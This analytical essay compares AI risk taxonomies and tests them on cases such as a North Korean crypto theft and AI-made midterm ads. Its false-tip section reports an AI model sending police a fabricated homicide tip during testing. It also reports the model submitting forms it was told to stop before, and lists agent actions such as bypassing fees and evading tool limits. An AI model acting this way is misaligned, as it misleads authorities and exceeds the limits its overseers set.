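| Geopolitical pressures | AI arms race; autonomous weapons; a "technopolar" world, in which technology companies rival states in power |
| Malicious usage | Misinformation and disinformation; defamation; cyberattacks |
| Environmental, social and ethical risks | Environmental impact; pressure on jobs; bias, discrimination and lack of accountability |
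| Privacy and trust violations | Surveillance; censorship; erosion of trust |

Arda calls this taxonomy "(geo)political" because it is meant to cover domestic as well as international politics, particularly in liberal democracies, so only the first category is about relations between states. Job losses are included because they could unsettle a political system. That breadth is reasonable for a list of things politicians should watch, but it makes the word "geopolitical" nearly useless for deciding who should act, since a government can deal with unemployment at home without consulting its rivals.

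Puscas wrote for diplomats and had the narrower purpose of preparing for confidence-building measures, the steps that states take to reduce mistrust, such as notifying each other of military exercises. Her taxonomy separates risks of the technology (safety failures, cyberattacks on AI systems and problems of human–machine interaction) from risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). This is close to the division between operational and geopolitical risk. Arda mentions a similar precedent from 2018, in which researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, divided the risks of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic.

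**Miscalculation** means misreading a situation or an adversary's intentions. Puscas notes that open sources make up 80 to 90% of intelligence work in many states, and AI can sort through such material in bulk. If a model summarises thousands of posts about troop trains heading for a border but omits the few that mention an annual exercise, a minister who reads the summary may mistake the exercise for preparations for an invasion. Puscas warns that AI in intelligence may look less risky than autonomous weapons but have equally devastating results.

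**Escalation** is an increase in the scope or intensity of a confrontation. It can be accidental, when someone uses a weapon incorrectly, or inadvertent, when a state deliberately does something it considers harmless but the other side considers intolerable. AI can add to both by speeding up events, which leaves less time to explain. Arda gives an example from 2023, when Russian jets damaged the propeller of an American surveillance drone and forced it down. American staff watched from a control room and did not retaliate. Arda suggests that an AI pilot might have interpreted the harassment as a major attack and responded automatically. This is speculation, but it illustrates the role of the staff, who could recognize that only a drone was under attack and accept its loss.

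**Proliferation** means the spread of weapons, including AI itself. Developers can repurpose software cheaply and move it across borders almost without restriction. Puscas adds that some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, already have latent autonomous functions that their owners might activate under competitive pressure. A description of what such a weapon does today would therefore leave out some of its capabilities.

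Researchers have used open-source AI software to design toxic molecules, but Puscas warns that a design on a computer may not translate easily into a physical weapon of mass destruction.

### How a race lowers safety margins

Chin defines geopolitical risk more narrowly than Arda or Puscas, as harm that comes from countries racing to develop AI rather than from anyone's use of it. The hazard is an unstable international environment, whereas Chin's account of a biological attack begins with a model that has dangerous capabilities. Almost any event could trigger the harm, and the consequence is conflict or war. Chin compares this to the Cold War, when rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union intensified wars that had local causes in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan.

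This definition would exclude the intelligence summary about the troop trains, because that harm comes directly from using AI. It seems too narrow for general use, since only governments can settle what happens after a misread troop movement. But it shows more clearly than the longer lists that AI can make war more likely before anyone has deployed it.

Public figures often describe AI development as a race. Arda quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". Chin cites David Sacks, then the US government's "AI and Crypto Czar", who argued that the country could keep its economic and military lead only by winning the race. Arda argues that even if the competition is not an arms race, as some analysts maintain, it may still be a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe, and the rival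 responds in kind.

Arda argues that a race can make autonomous weapons less robust, and so more dangerous, because armies adopt them sooner. A simple model shows why two sensible governments might both accept this danger.

Suppose two rival states are each developing an AI system for air defence. Each can test it for 12 months or for 6. After 12 months of testing, the system has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. After 6 months, the chance is 10%. An accident on either side costs both states 100 units, since it could start a war. If one state finishes earlier than the other, it gains a lead that is worth 20 units to it and costs its rival 20. The table gives the expected result for the state making the choice:

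| | Rival tests for 12 months | Rival tests for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests for 12 months** | −4 | −32 |
| **State tests for 6 months** | +8 | −20 |

If the rival tests for 12 months, the state does better by testing for 6, which gives it +8 rather than −4. If the rival tests for 6 months, the state still does better by testing for 6, which gives it −20 rather than −32. The rival reasons the same way, so both states cut their testing and end up at −20 instead of the −4 they would each have had by testing for 12 months. Neither gains a lead, and the expected number of accidents rises fivefold.

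The result depends on how much a lead is worth. A state that cuts the tests loses 8 units through the extra accident risk from its own system, so cutting them makes sense only if the lead is worth more than 8. If the lead were worth 5, both states would test for the full 12 months without any treaty.

But the states act on what they believe a lead is worth, and capability claims can change that belief. Suppose the true value is 5, but an intelligence agency tells its government that the rival's new system "knows how to defeat our defences". The government now puts the value of a lead at 20 and cuts its tests. If the rival notices and draws the same conclusion, the two states will race even though the claim was wrong. Arda points out that it is hard to predict how powerful AI weapons will be or how a rival will use them, so such mistakes are easy to make.

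The model is a simplification. Real states meet repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that cuts corners or reward one that doesn't. They may also care about accidents for domestic reasons. On the other hand, a state usually can't see how long its rival tests, which makes a promise to test for 12 months hard to trust. Arda adds that AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons were, because private companies do much of the development and there are more than two sides.

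### Who could remedy it?

One way to classify AI risks is by who could remedy them. A risk is operational if an operator could remedy it, perhaps under pressure from its own government, and geopolitical if the remedy needs the agreement of other states.

This test separates "geopolitical" from "military". The Patriot incidents involved an army, missiles and deaths, but the army could improve its training and displays by itself, so the risk was operational. A race between two companies in one country isn't geopolitical either, because one government can impose the same testing rules on both. The race becomes geopolitical if the companies are in rival countries, because each government will worry that strict rules at home will help the other side.

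The test also explains why proliferation is so difficult. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so when it found a remedy in June, it could update the whole affected fleet in about two weeks. A state that discovers a dangerous flaw in an autonomous weapon can update its own stock, but it can't recall copies of the software that have reached other armies. Domestic law may not cover even the state's own weapons. Arda notes that the EU's AI Act exempts systems designed exclusively for military purposes.

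A company may have the power to fix a risk and still fail to do so. Besides the freeway closures, Waymo faces a federal investigation into whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. The risk is still operational because no foreign government is preventing a better one.

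Many risks are both operational and geopolitical. In the example of the geese at the border post, the army can improve its software alone, but it needs the other side's agreement to set up a hotline. An assessor would do better to record the operational and geopolitical parts separately than to argue about which label fits the whole risk.

A further difficulty in the air-defence race is that a state may have no reason to take a step that it could take. Either state could return to 12 months of testing on its own. That would reduce the expected number of accidents from 0.20 to 0.12, which benefits both sides, but the state would fall from −20 to −32 because its rival would gain the lead. Returning to 12 months is attractive only if both states do it.

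Engineers can still help without a treaty. If they found a better testing method that cut the accident risk after 6 months from 10% to 3%, each state's expected loss would fall from 20 units to 6. The incentive to race would remain, so both states would go on racing and the geopolitical risk would persist. It is therefore best to ask who could remedy each part of a risk.

### Is "structural" a kind of risk?

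Many writers would call the air-defence race a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea to cover harm that people miss when they divide risks into accidents and misuse. They described how conditions in the world can affect AI and how AI can affect those conditions. For example, competition can lead a company to cut its testing, and AI that improves sensors can make a country's hidden missiles easier to find. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may be quicker to use them, even if every AI system involved works perfectly and nobody wants a war.

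People who use the idea disagree about whether "structural" names a kind of risk or a way of looking at any risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay written with Jess Whittlestone, mostly defends the second view. It compares AI risk to avalanches. Someone who wants to prevent avalanches could try to stop each careless hiker, but there are many hikers and one is enough to cause an avalanche, so it may work better to look at how steep the trails are. Steepness isn't a separate type of avalanche, so it would make no sense to ask what percentage of avalanches are "steepness avalanches". Likewise, on this view, it makes sense to ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

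The essay's main example is the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian (the essay mistakenly refers to a passenger). Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious compared with its competitors. Their decision was partly a mistake and partly a response to competition, so a scheme that treated accidents and structural risks as mutually exclusive would misdescribe it.

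There is also a case for treating structural risk as a separate category. The essay concedes that some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as the hidden missiles example and the possibility that AI favours large companies so strongly that markets become monopolies. A taxonomy limited to accident and misuse would leave these risks out. A separate label can also indicate that different methods are needed. Chin uses "structural" as a common name for risks that arise mainly through feedback loops and cascades, and recommends analysing them with methods that examine a whole system of controls instead of a single chain of causes. But feedback loops and bad incentives are different. Uber's engineers faced an incentive without any loop, while trading programs can cause a market crash through feedback even when no firm has cut corners.

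Treating structure as a perspective seems right for most cases. A practical compromise would be to make it a flag that can go on any incident, as ORX does with AI, and to keep a separate category for the few risks that fit nowhere else.

A commenter on the essay objected that even this wording understates people's responsibility. In the commenter's view, Uber's engineers must have realised that the car would be less safe, so it was inappropriate to call the crash an accident. The essay's author largely agreed, and had also come to think the whole vocabulary was needlessly abstract. Things usually go wrong through some mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives, and it is unclear what "mostly structural" would mean.

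The discussion under the essay also includes a finer scale taken from law, which runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness (a known chance of harm) and negligence (a chance that someone should have known about), to pure accident. This scale classifies harms by what people knew, whereas structure concerns the pressures they were under. A defence minister who shortens tests because of a rival's behaviour, knowing that this raises the accident risk from 2% to 10%, is reckless on the legal scale. The rival's behaviour still explains the decision, and would be the first thing to change to prevent another like it.

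## What are informational and narrative risks?

In the air-defence race, a mistaken report about a rival's weapon could make both states cut their tests. This is a narrative risk, because the harm comes from a story about AI rather than from the weapon itself. If a third country had used AI to forge the report, there would also be an informational risk, because the falsehood would have come from AI output. Both risks work through false beliefs, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. A developer can make a model more accurate or label its output, but neither step would help an intelligence agency that overrates a rival's software.

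### How AI output misleads people

Informational risk has three mechanisms. Users may believe a system's errors, someone may use a system to deceive people on purpose, and people may gradually stop trusting records they used to share. The MIT repository spreads these over three of its seven domains. Slattery and colleagues gave these figures for the relevant subdomains in 2025, when the repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents:

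| Mechanism | Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that users believe | False or misleading information | 3% | 37% |
| Errors that users believe | Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% |
| Deliberate influence | Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | 6% | 51% |
| Loss of a shared record | Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 1% | 16% |

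Slattery and colleagues define false or misleading information as a risk from AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread it. People who act on the resulting beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm. How many errors people end up believing depends on how often the system is wrong and how much they check. If an assistant gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong and its users, knowing this, check nine answers in ten, about 10 errors get through. If the developer then cuts the errors to 10 in 1,000 and users respond by checking only one answer in ten, 9 errors get through. The users do much less checking and may well be better off, but their beliefs are hardly more accurate. For this reason overreliance belongs with informational risk, although the repository puts it under human-computer interaction.

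The deliberate influence subdomain covers disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, and automated censorship and propaganda. Better models can make this problem worse. A propagandist with ten writers might try a few versions of a false story, whereas one with a capable model could produce a thousand, test each on a small audience, and keep the one that spreads furthest. The propagandist still needs a way to reach people, which a model doesn't provide by itself.

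The repository limits the loss of consensus reality to highly personalised misinformation that creates "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs. This definition is narrower than the name suggests, because people can lose a shared record without any personalised content, and even without believing anything false.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1% chance that a senator took a bribe, and then sees a video of it happening. If the senator is guilty, the chance that such a video would surface is, say, 50%. When convincing forgeries were hard to make, the chance of one surfacing about an innocent senator was perhaps 1 in 2,000. The video was therefore 1,000 times as likely to surface if the senator was guilty, so the voter should have raised the estimate from 1% to about 91%. If cheap AI increases the chance of a forgery to 1 in 20, the video is only 10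 times as likely to surface if the senator is guilty, and the estimate should rise to about 9%.

The voter reasons correctly in both cases, and the video may be genuine in both. The harm is that real evidence has lost most of its power to persuade, which helps a corrupt senator. Labels on AI-generated videos don't solve this, because a forger would leave the label off. Voters would need some way to verify genuine footage.

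### How serious do experts think it is?

In the 2025 version of the repository, much as in the 2026 one, misinformation appeared in 46% of documents but made up only 4% of the risks, because most writers mention it only briefly. About 30 documents supplied some 64 misinformation entries, roughly two each, while documents that covered AI system safety supplied between eight and nine entries each. Writers seem to divide technical failures into many separate risks but treat false information as one or two. Loss of consensus reality has only about 16 entries in total.

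Some of the same researchers later asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the severity of the repository's 24 risk subdomains (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included academics, government policymakers and people who manage AI risk at financial firms. An Australian bank funded the work and reviewed the design.

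Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. The experts did this once on the assumption that nobody would add new safeguards, and again on the assumption that governments and organisations would add cost-effective ones. These were the five most severe risks without new safeguards:

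| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information is on this list despite having the lowest chance of catastrophe of the five, so the experts must have expected it to cause fairly serious harm even without a catastrophe. With new safeguards, its chance of catastrophe fell to 10% or less, while the chances for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralisation all stayed above 10%.

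Accidental falsehood made the top five for severity, but deliberate disinformation didn't. The order changed when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1% of experts, and loss of consensus reality, which makes up 1% of the repository's entries, tied for fourth with 21.6%. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have got 12.5%.

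The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and different people rated each risk. The probabilities are also doubtful as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Intangible harms make the risks even harder to compare, because two experts can agree about what false information will do to democracy but disagree about whether that is as bad as a million deaths. The survey is good evidence that specialists put false information in the same class as weapons and cyberattacks, but much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe is about 13%.

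### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first US national elections with heavy spending on AI-generated ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 ads and about $20 million in May 2026, then 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a total of 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final figure as $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

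These totals include the estimated spending on every ad that the Wesleyan researchers found to have been made or enhanced with AI, whether or not it was deceptive. An ad in which AI supplied a shot of two people shaking hands therefore counts the same as one with a fabricated speech. The money also paid for promotion, and campaigns would presumably have spent much of it on ordinary ads if AI video hadn't existed.

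However, the counts are too low. The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visual signs of AI. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, says the researchers catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of a Maine candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but miss subtler uses.

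In September, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, had no disclaimer about AI. By October, the share of ads without one had passed 70%. The true share is probably higher, because a disclaimer makes an ad easier to find. If the October count missed 100 ads and none of them had a disclaimer, the share would be at least 79%.

Leaving out a disclaimer was often legal. No federal law covered AI in political ads. According to the legal guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 states had passed some kind of rule by June 2026, but the rules varied. Enforcement can also come too late to help voters. In July, Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), reported that the state was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican congressional candidate who had already lost the primary, had broken its two-year-old disclosure law.

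The Texas Senate race shows how varied the content was. One ad from the Republican, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a fabricated monologue on God and gender. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, also examined clips in which Talarico appears to read posts from X. The posts were real, but the clips of him reading them were fake, including whatever tone and expression the ad's makers had chosen. A viewer would learn from a disclaimer that AI was involved, but not which part was false.

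None of these counts shows whether the ads changed anyone's beliefs or votes. Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters might absorb false claims even from ads they recognise as AI, or decide to believe nothing. He also expected candidates to spend more time rebutting falsehoods and less on their own platforms. Ridout studies political advertising and his predictions are plausible, but they aren't measurements.

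The election results can't settle the question either. Campaigns spend most where races are close, and nearly all the AI ads came from one side, so the effect of AI would be hard to separate from the effects of money and party. The useful comparison is the same as for uplift. A researcher could show one random group of voters an AI-generated attack ad and another group a conventional ad with the same message, then compare what they believe a week later. Comparing the AI ad with no ad would mostly measure the effect of attack ads in general.

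PolitiFact found that AI did not play an outsized role in election misinformation in 2024, because people trying to mislead voters still relied mainly on older methods such as staged or mislabelled images. This offers only limited reassurance, because campaigns were then wary of a backlash against AI, and by 2026 many of them clearly no longer were.

### Stories about AI

Narrative risk can come from stories about AI, even when AI produces nothing. Suppose a school district is considering tutoring software that costs $2 million. The software would be worth $5 million if it worked and nothing if it didn't, so the district should buy it only if the chance that it works is above 40%. If the true chance is 30% but a sales presentation persuades the district that it is 80%, the district will buy the software and lose $500,000 on average. Dismissive stories can be just as costly. If the true chance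 is 60% but a scornful article persuades the district that it is 20%, the district will give up an average gain of $1 million. An exaggeration from 50% to 90% would do no harm, because the district would have bought the software anyway.

In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied how companies tell such stories. They collected web pages on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described their AI models, focusing on models released in 2024 and 2025. They read the material closely and discussed it in weekly meetings. The method was interpretive, so the paper doesn't count how often each kind of claim appears.

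They found long lists that presented very different things as if they were all of one kind. OpenAI's examples of uses for GPT-5 included "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk". Meta listed six "capabilities" for one model: English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. The lists generally include no criteria for success at any item. A reader who has seen the model write a decent poem may therefore assume it is equally good at understanding cancer risk, where mistakes matter far more.

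The companies supported these lists with example prompts and benchmark scores. To illustrate the claim that users can "learn anything", Google used a video in which its Gemini model turns a scientific paper into interactive graphics. The video shows that the model can make graphics, but not that anybody learned from them. Companies also often describe GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, as "PhD-level", although Zhang and colleagues point out that completing a PhD has little to do with answering exam questions.

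Zhang and colleagues trace this style to the way employers and educators describe workers as bundles of skills, where "listening", "Photoshop" and "French" can share a list. They argue that the style helps AI companies and institutions find common ground, and cite an American university whose provost's office promoted AI tools "designed to be an expert in almost any topic you desire". They argue that correcting exaggerations is not enough, because even an accurate list of capabilities encourages people to see teaching or care as a set of separate tasks that a product could take over.

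This argument goes beyond narrative risk, because it would apply even if every claim were true. The paper provides limited evidence about false stories. Zhang and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the companies' claims are true, yet they conclude that reports of what AI can do are misleading and that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Marketing pages can't establish either point. The paper also doesn't measure how the pages affect readers, which would take experiments on wording. Its close reading does show how a company can give an impression of broad ability while making few claims that anyone could check.

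The stories people tell about AI's dangers also change over time. The online forum LessWrong has been a centre of debate about AI risk for over a decade. Researchers analysed 884 of its posts from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They distinguished abstract risks, such as a future superintelligence that escapes control, from tangible ones, such as criminals using current models to write malware. They used software to compare each post with 32 sample sentences of each type. The share of posts closer to the tangible type rose from 28.5% to 39.5%.

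Many posts mixed the two types, so the researchers thought the 11-point rise probably overstated the change, although more cautious measures also showed a shift. In a check on 40 posts, the software's results matched the researchers' joint judgement 85% of the time. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, which suggests the forum hadn't split into camps. A comparison of two years can't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift, particularly as GPT-4 came out less than four months later. It also doesn't show whether the forum's picture of the danger became more accurate, because a new product can draw attention to the risks it makes visible even if they aren't the largest.

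### Is talk about AI a risk of AI?

Someone could object that narrative risk isn't an AI risk at all. A school district that wastes money on software has a purchasing problem, and the same thing could happen with any oversold product. Zhang and colleagues accept that every technology attracts such stories. The category could also become too broad, since almost every bad decision about AI involves some mistaken belief. Worse, people could use it to dismiss opponents. A company could call its critics' warnings a narrative risk, and the critics could say the same about the company's forecasts, without either side checking the facts.

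The usual reply is that stories about AI influence how much of it companies build, which laws govern it and how people use it. Zhang and colleagues note that the industry depends heavily on venture capital and government investment, and that a general-purpose model has no obvious use until somebody describes one. A legislature that believes models can't help anyone build a weapon has no reason to require tests for that ability.

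The reply is right that false stories have consequences, but the category could still grow or be abused. A stricter standard would help with both problems. Before recording a narrative risk, an assessor should be able to identify the story, show that it is false or badly exaggerated, and point to a decision that depends on it. The case of the district that believed in an 80% chance of success meets this standard. Zhang and colleagues' university example doesn't yet, because nobody has shown that a more sober description would have led the university to turn the tools down.

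Some cases are both informational and narrative. Suppose a chatbot with no connection to any bank tells a customer that it has confirmed a refund with the bank. The false statement is AI output, and it also misrepresents what the AI can do. The developer could train the model to stop making such statements, and the company running the chatbot could tell customers which records the chatbot can see.

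## How well do the categories fit real events?

### The Binance theft

On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within days the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). US agencies have repeatedly warned that such thefts help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes, as Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

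AI seems to have played a small part in the Binance theft. Binance's investigation, reported by Futurism in November 2026, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In the Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only this tool, which was Binance's own, was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

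Hackers planned and carried out the theft, so most coders using the MIT causal taxonomy would choose "human" as the entity. A coder who wanted to record what the AI contributed might choose "AI" if the hijacked tool took a step the hackers couldn't have taken themselves.

Whether the event counts as intentional depends on whose goal the coder has in mind, which the taxonomy doesn't specify. The hackers expected to steal money, but Binance didn't expect its tool to help them. Timing is easier to classify because Binance was already using the tool.

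The hijacking could fit two of the seven domains. "Privacy and security" includes attacks on AI systems, such as this one. "Malicious actors and misuse" has a subdomain with "cyberattacks" in its name, but that subdomain's description is about people using AI to develop weapons, including malicious software. A coder will probably choose "Malicious actors and misuse" after reading only the names, but "Privacy and security" after reading the descriptions.

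The theft's setting is partly operational and partly geopolitical. Binance could restrict what its AI tool can do, but it can't arrest hackers whom a foreign government protects. The geopolitical part depends on the FBI being right about North Korea. If the thieves turned out to be ordinary criminals, the setting would change, but the entity, intent and timing would stay the same.

None of these labels shows how much of the loss to attribute to AI. Suppose the hackers had an 80% chance of succeeding without the tool. The tool would then have raised their chance by at most 20 percentage points, which corresponds to about $1.3 billion of the $6.3 billion. A database that attributed the whole loss to AI would overstate the tool's contribution about fivefold.

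### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was on a police site that collects information about open cases.

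Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields blank.

A filter marked the tip as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic found the tip in its test records on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (8 October by Anthropic's account). The police called the delay unacceptable.

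"AI" is the obvious choice for the entity, because the model decided to send the form. A coder could also defend "human", because people at Anthropic had sent the model to live websites with instructions that did not rule out submitting forms, and the AI Incident Database counts improper use of an AI system as a human cause.

Anthropic said that Claude seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) objects that this explains what the model meant but doesn't change what was submitted, since nothing in a tip box distinguishes example content from testimony. The objection is right about the danger to the police, but it doesn't settle how to code intent. Submitting a form was an expected result of performing a task on that page, but misleading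 a murder inquiry may not have been. The coder has to decide which of these outcomes to classify.

Other tests show why the model's expectations matter. In one, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page. Even the submission was a mistake in those cases, but a website's records would look the same if Claude had submitted the forms on purpose.

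Timing is ambiguous too. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, which suggests "after deployment", but deployment in the taxonomy means use by end users, and only the developer was using the model here.

The tip could belong to the misinformation domain or to AI system safety, either as a lack of robustness or as a conflict with human goals. Its setting is both operational, because Anthropic could change its tests without anyone else's agreement, and informational, because a false statement entered police records.

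Here are the main choices on which two careful coders could differ:

| | Binance theft | False tip |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, because hackers carried it out; or AI, if the tool took a decisive step | AI, because the model sent the form; or human, because staff sent the model to live sites |
| Intent | Intentional for the hackers; or unintentional for Binance | Intentional, if the outcome is a submitted form; or unintentional, if it is a misled inquiry |
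| Timing | After deployment | After, because the model was on sale; or before, because only its developer was using it |
| Domain | Privacy and security, for the attack on the tool; or malicious actors, for the theft | Misinformation, for the false text; or AI system safety, for the model's behaviour |
| Setting | Operational, for Binance's security; or geopolitical, for North Korea's part | Operational, for Anthropic's tests; or informational, for the police records |

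Without "other", the causal taxonomy allows eight combinations of entity, intent and timing. A coder could defend six of them for the false tip. The two in which humans intended the result seem indefensible, since nobody at Anthropic expected a false tip. If coders had to judge timing by who was using the system on that occasion, and intent by the outcome that could do harm, only two combinations would remain, assuming that Anthropic is right about the model's purpose.

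Anthropic's report disclosing the tip, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), avoids much of this difficulty by sorting incidents by what the model did. Its four categories are running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool. The tip clearly belongs in the category for sensitive forms. These categories are less useful for assigning responsibility, but engineers can use them directly to decide what to block.

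People could also disagree about whether the tip counts as an incident. It was probably only a hazard in the OECD's terms, because the spam filter stopped it before it could mislead a detective.

### How often coders are unsure

In the 2025 version of the MIT repository, coders marked 20% of risks "other" for entity, 31% for intent and 25% for timing, according to Slattery and colleagues. Some of the sources were vague, so the taxonomy isn't to blame for every "other" label, but these labels still limit its use as a filter. Between 24% and 69% of the risks have a definite label on all three variables, depending on how much the "other" cases overlap.

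Real events seem to fit the categories much better. The AI Incident Database applies the MIT taxonomy to 988 incidents, and its taxonomy page, *MIT*, shows "other" for only 12 of them on intent and 8 on timing, with a similarly low figure on entity. However, software assigned these labels automatically. The low figures show that it nearly always chose a definite label, which it could also do for the false tip. They don't show that careful people would choose the same label.

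The incidents are also spread unevenly across the domains:

- The five largest domains contain 948 incidents. That leaves about 40 for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which together make up 26% of the risks in the 2025 repository.
- Of the 261 incidents under AI system safety, 253 are cases of poor capability or robustness.
- Fraud and large-scale influence account for 277 of the 283 incidents under malicious actors, leaving about 6 for cyberattacks and weapons.

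A category can be nearly empty even when the danger it covers isn't rare. Growing inequality and races between countries are hard to tie to a date, and hackers who use AI have good reason to hide it. The database also still uses an older version of the taxonomy, which lacks the subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting, so those incidents have to go in other categories.

A better test of the categories would have two people classify the same incidents independently. The database's description of its MIT classifications gives no figure for agreement between coders. Even a high figure could mislead, because people sometimes agree by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

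$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means the coders agree on every case, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

The correction matters a lot for timing because 97% of the incidents are labeled "after deployment". Two coders who assigned labels at random in the database's proportions, without reading any reports, would agree about 94% of the time. If real coders agreed on 97% of incidents, kappa for timing would be only about 0.49. The same 97% agreement on intent would give a kappa of about 0.94, because the incidents are split much more evenly between intentional and unintentional. A study of agreement should therefore report each variable separately and include many awkward cases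 like the false tip.

Besides the MIT taxonomy, the database's *List of taxonomies* includes two others, each the responsibility of its contributors. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and describes harms of interest to policymakers, with fields such as the sector in which an organisation used the system. The other, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for, which technology it used and how it failed technically. The CSET taxonomy would describe the false tip as an event in law enforcement and the other would describe it as a failure of a web agent, and both descriptions could be correct. Recording an event under several schemes takes more work, but then no single label has to serve the police, policymakers and engineers.

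Researchers have also applied risk categories to laws. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET mapped more than 1,000 governance documents from the AGORA collection, using taxonomies of risks, actors, industry sectors, stages of an AI system's life, legislative status and technical scope. The other taxonomies are needed because a risk label alone gives little information about a law. For example, a binding rule for banks and a failed bill about schools might both mention privacy.

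This mapping makes it easier to find laws about a given risk, but it is a weak test of whether anyone has dealt with that risk. If 200 documents mention cyberattacks, the category will look well covered even if 190 of them only recommend further study. A reader would still have to check what the other ten require.

### When a list becomes a rule

Gaps in a checklist matter more once the list becomes part of a rule. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four named systemic risks, including cyber offence and loss of control.

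The Code also asks signatories to look for other systemic risks. Chin lists the features the Code uses to help identify them, including high speed, cascading effects and consequences that are difficult to reverse. An invented tip in a spam folder would probably not qualify. A developer must assess cyber offence even if it thinks the danger is small, but it assesses a fifth risk only if it decides that one exists, which gives it more work.

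The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a broader approach in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide that covers 12 risks. They include information about weapons, harmful bias, intellectual property, environmental impacts, information security, and "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model presents confidently. Loss of control has no entry of its own. A company could therefore examine quite different dangers in the same model depending on which list it followed.

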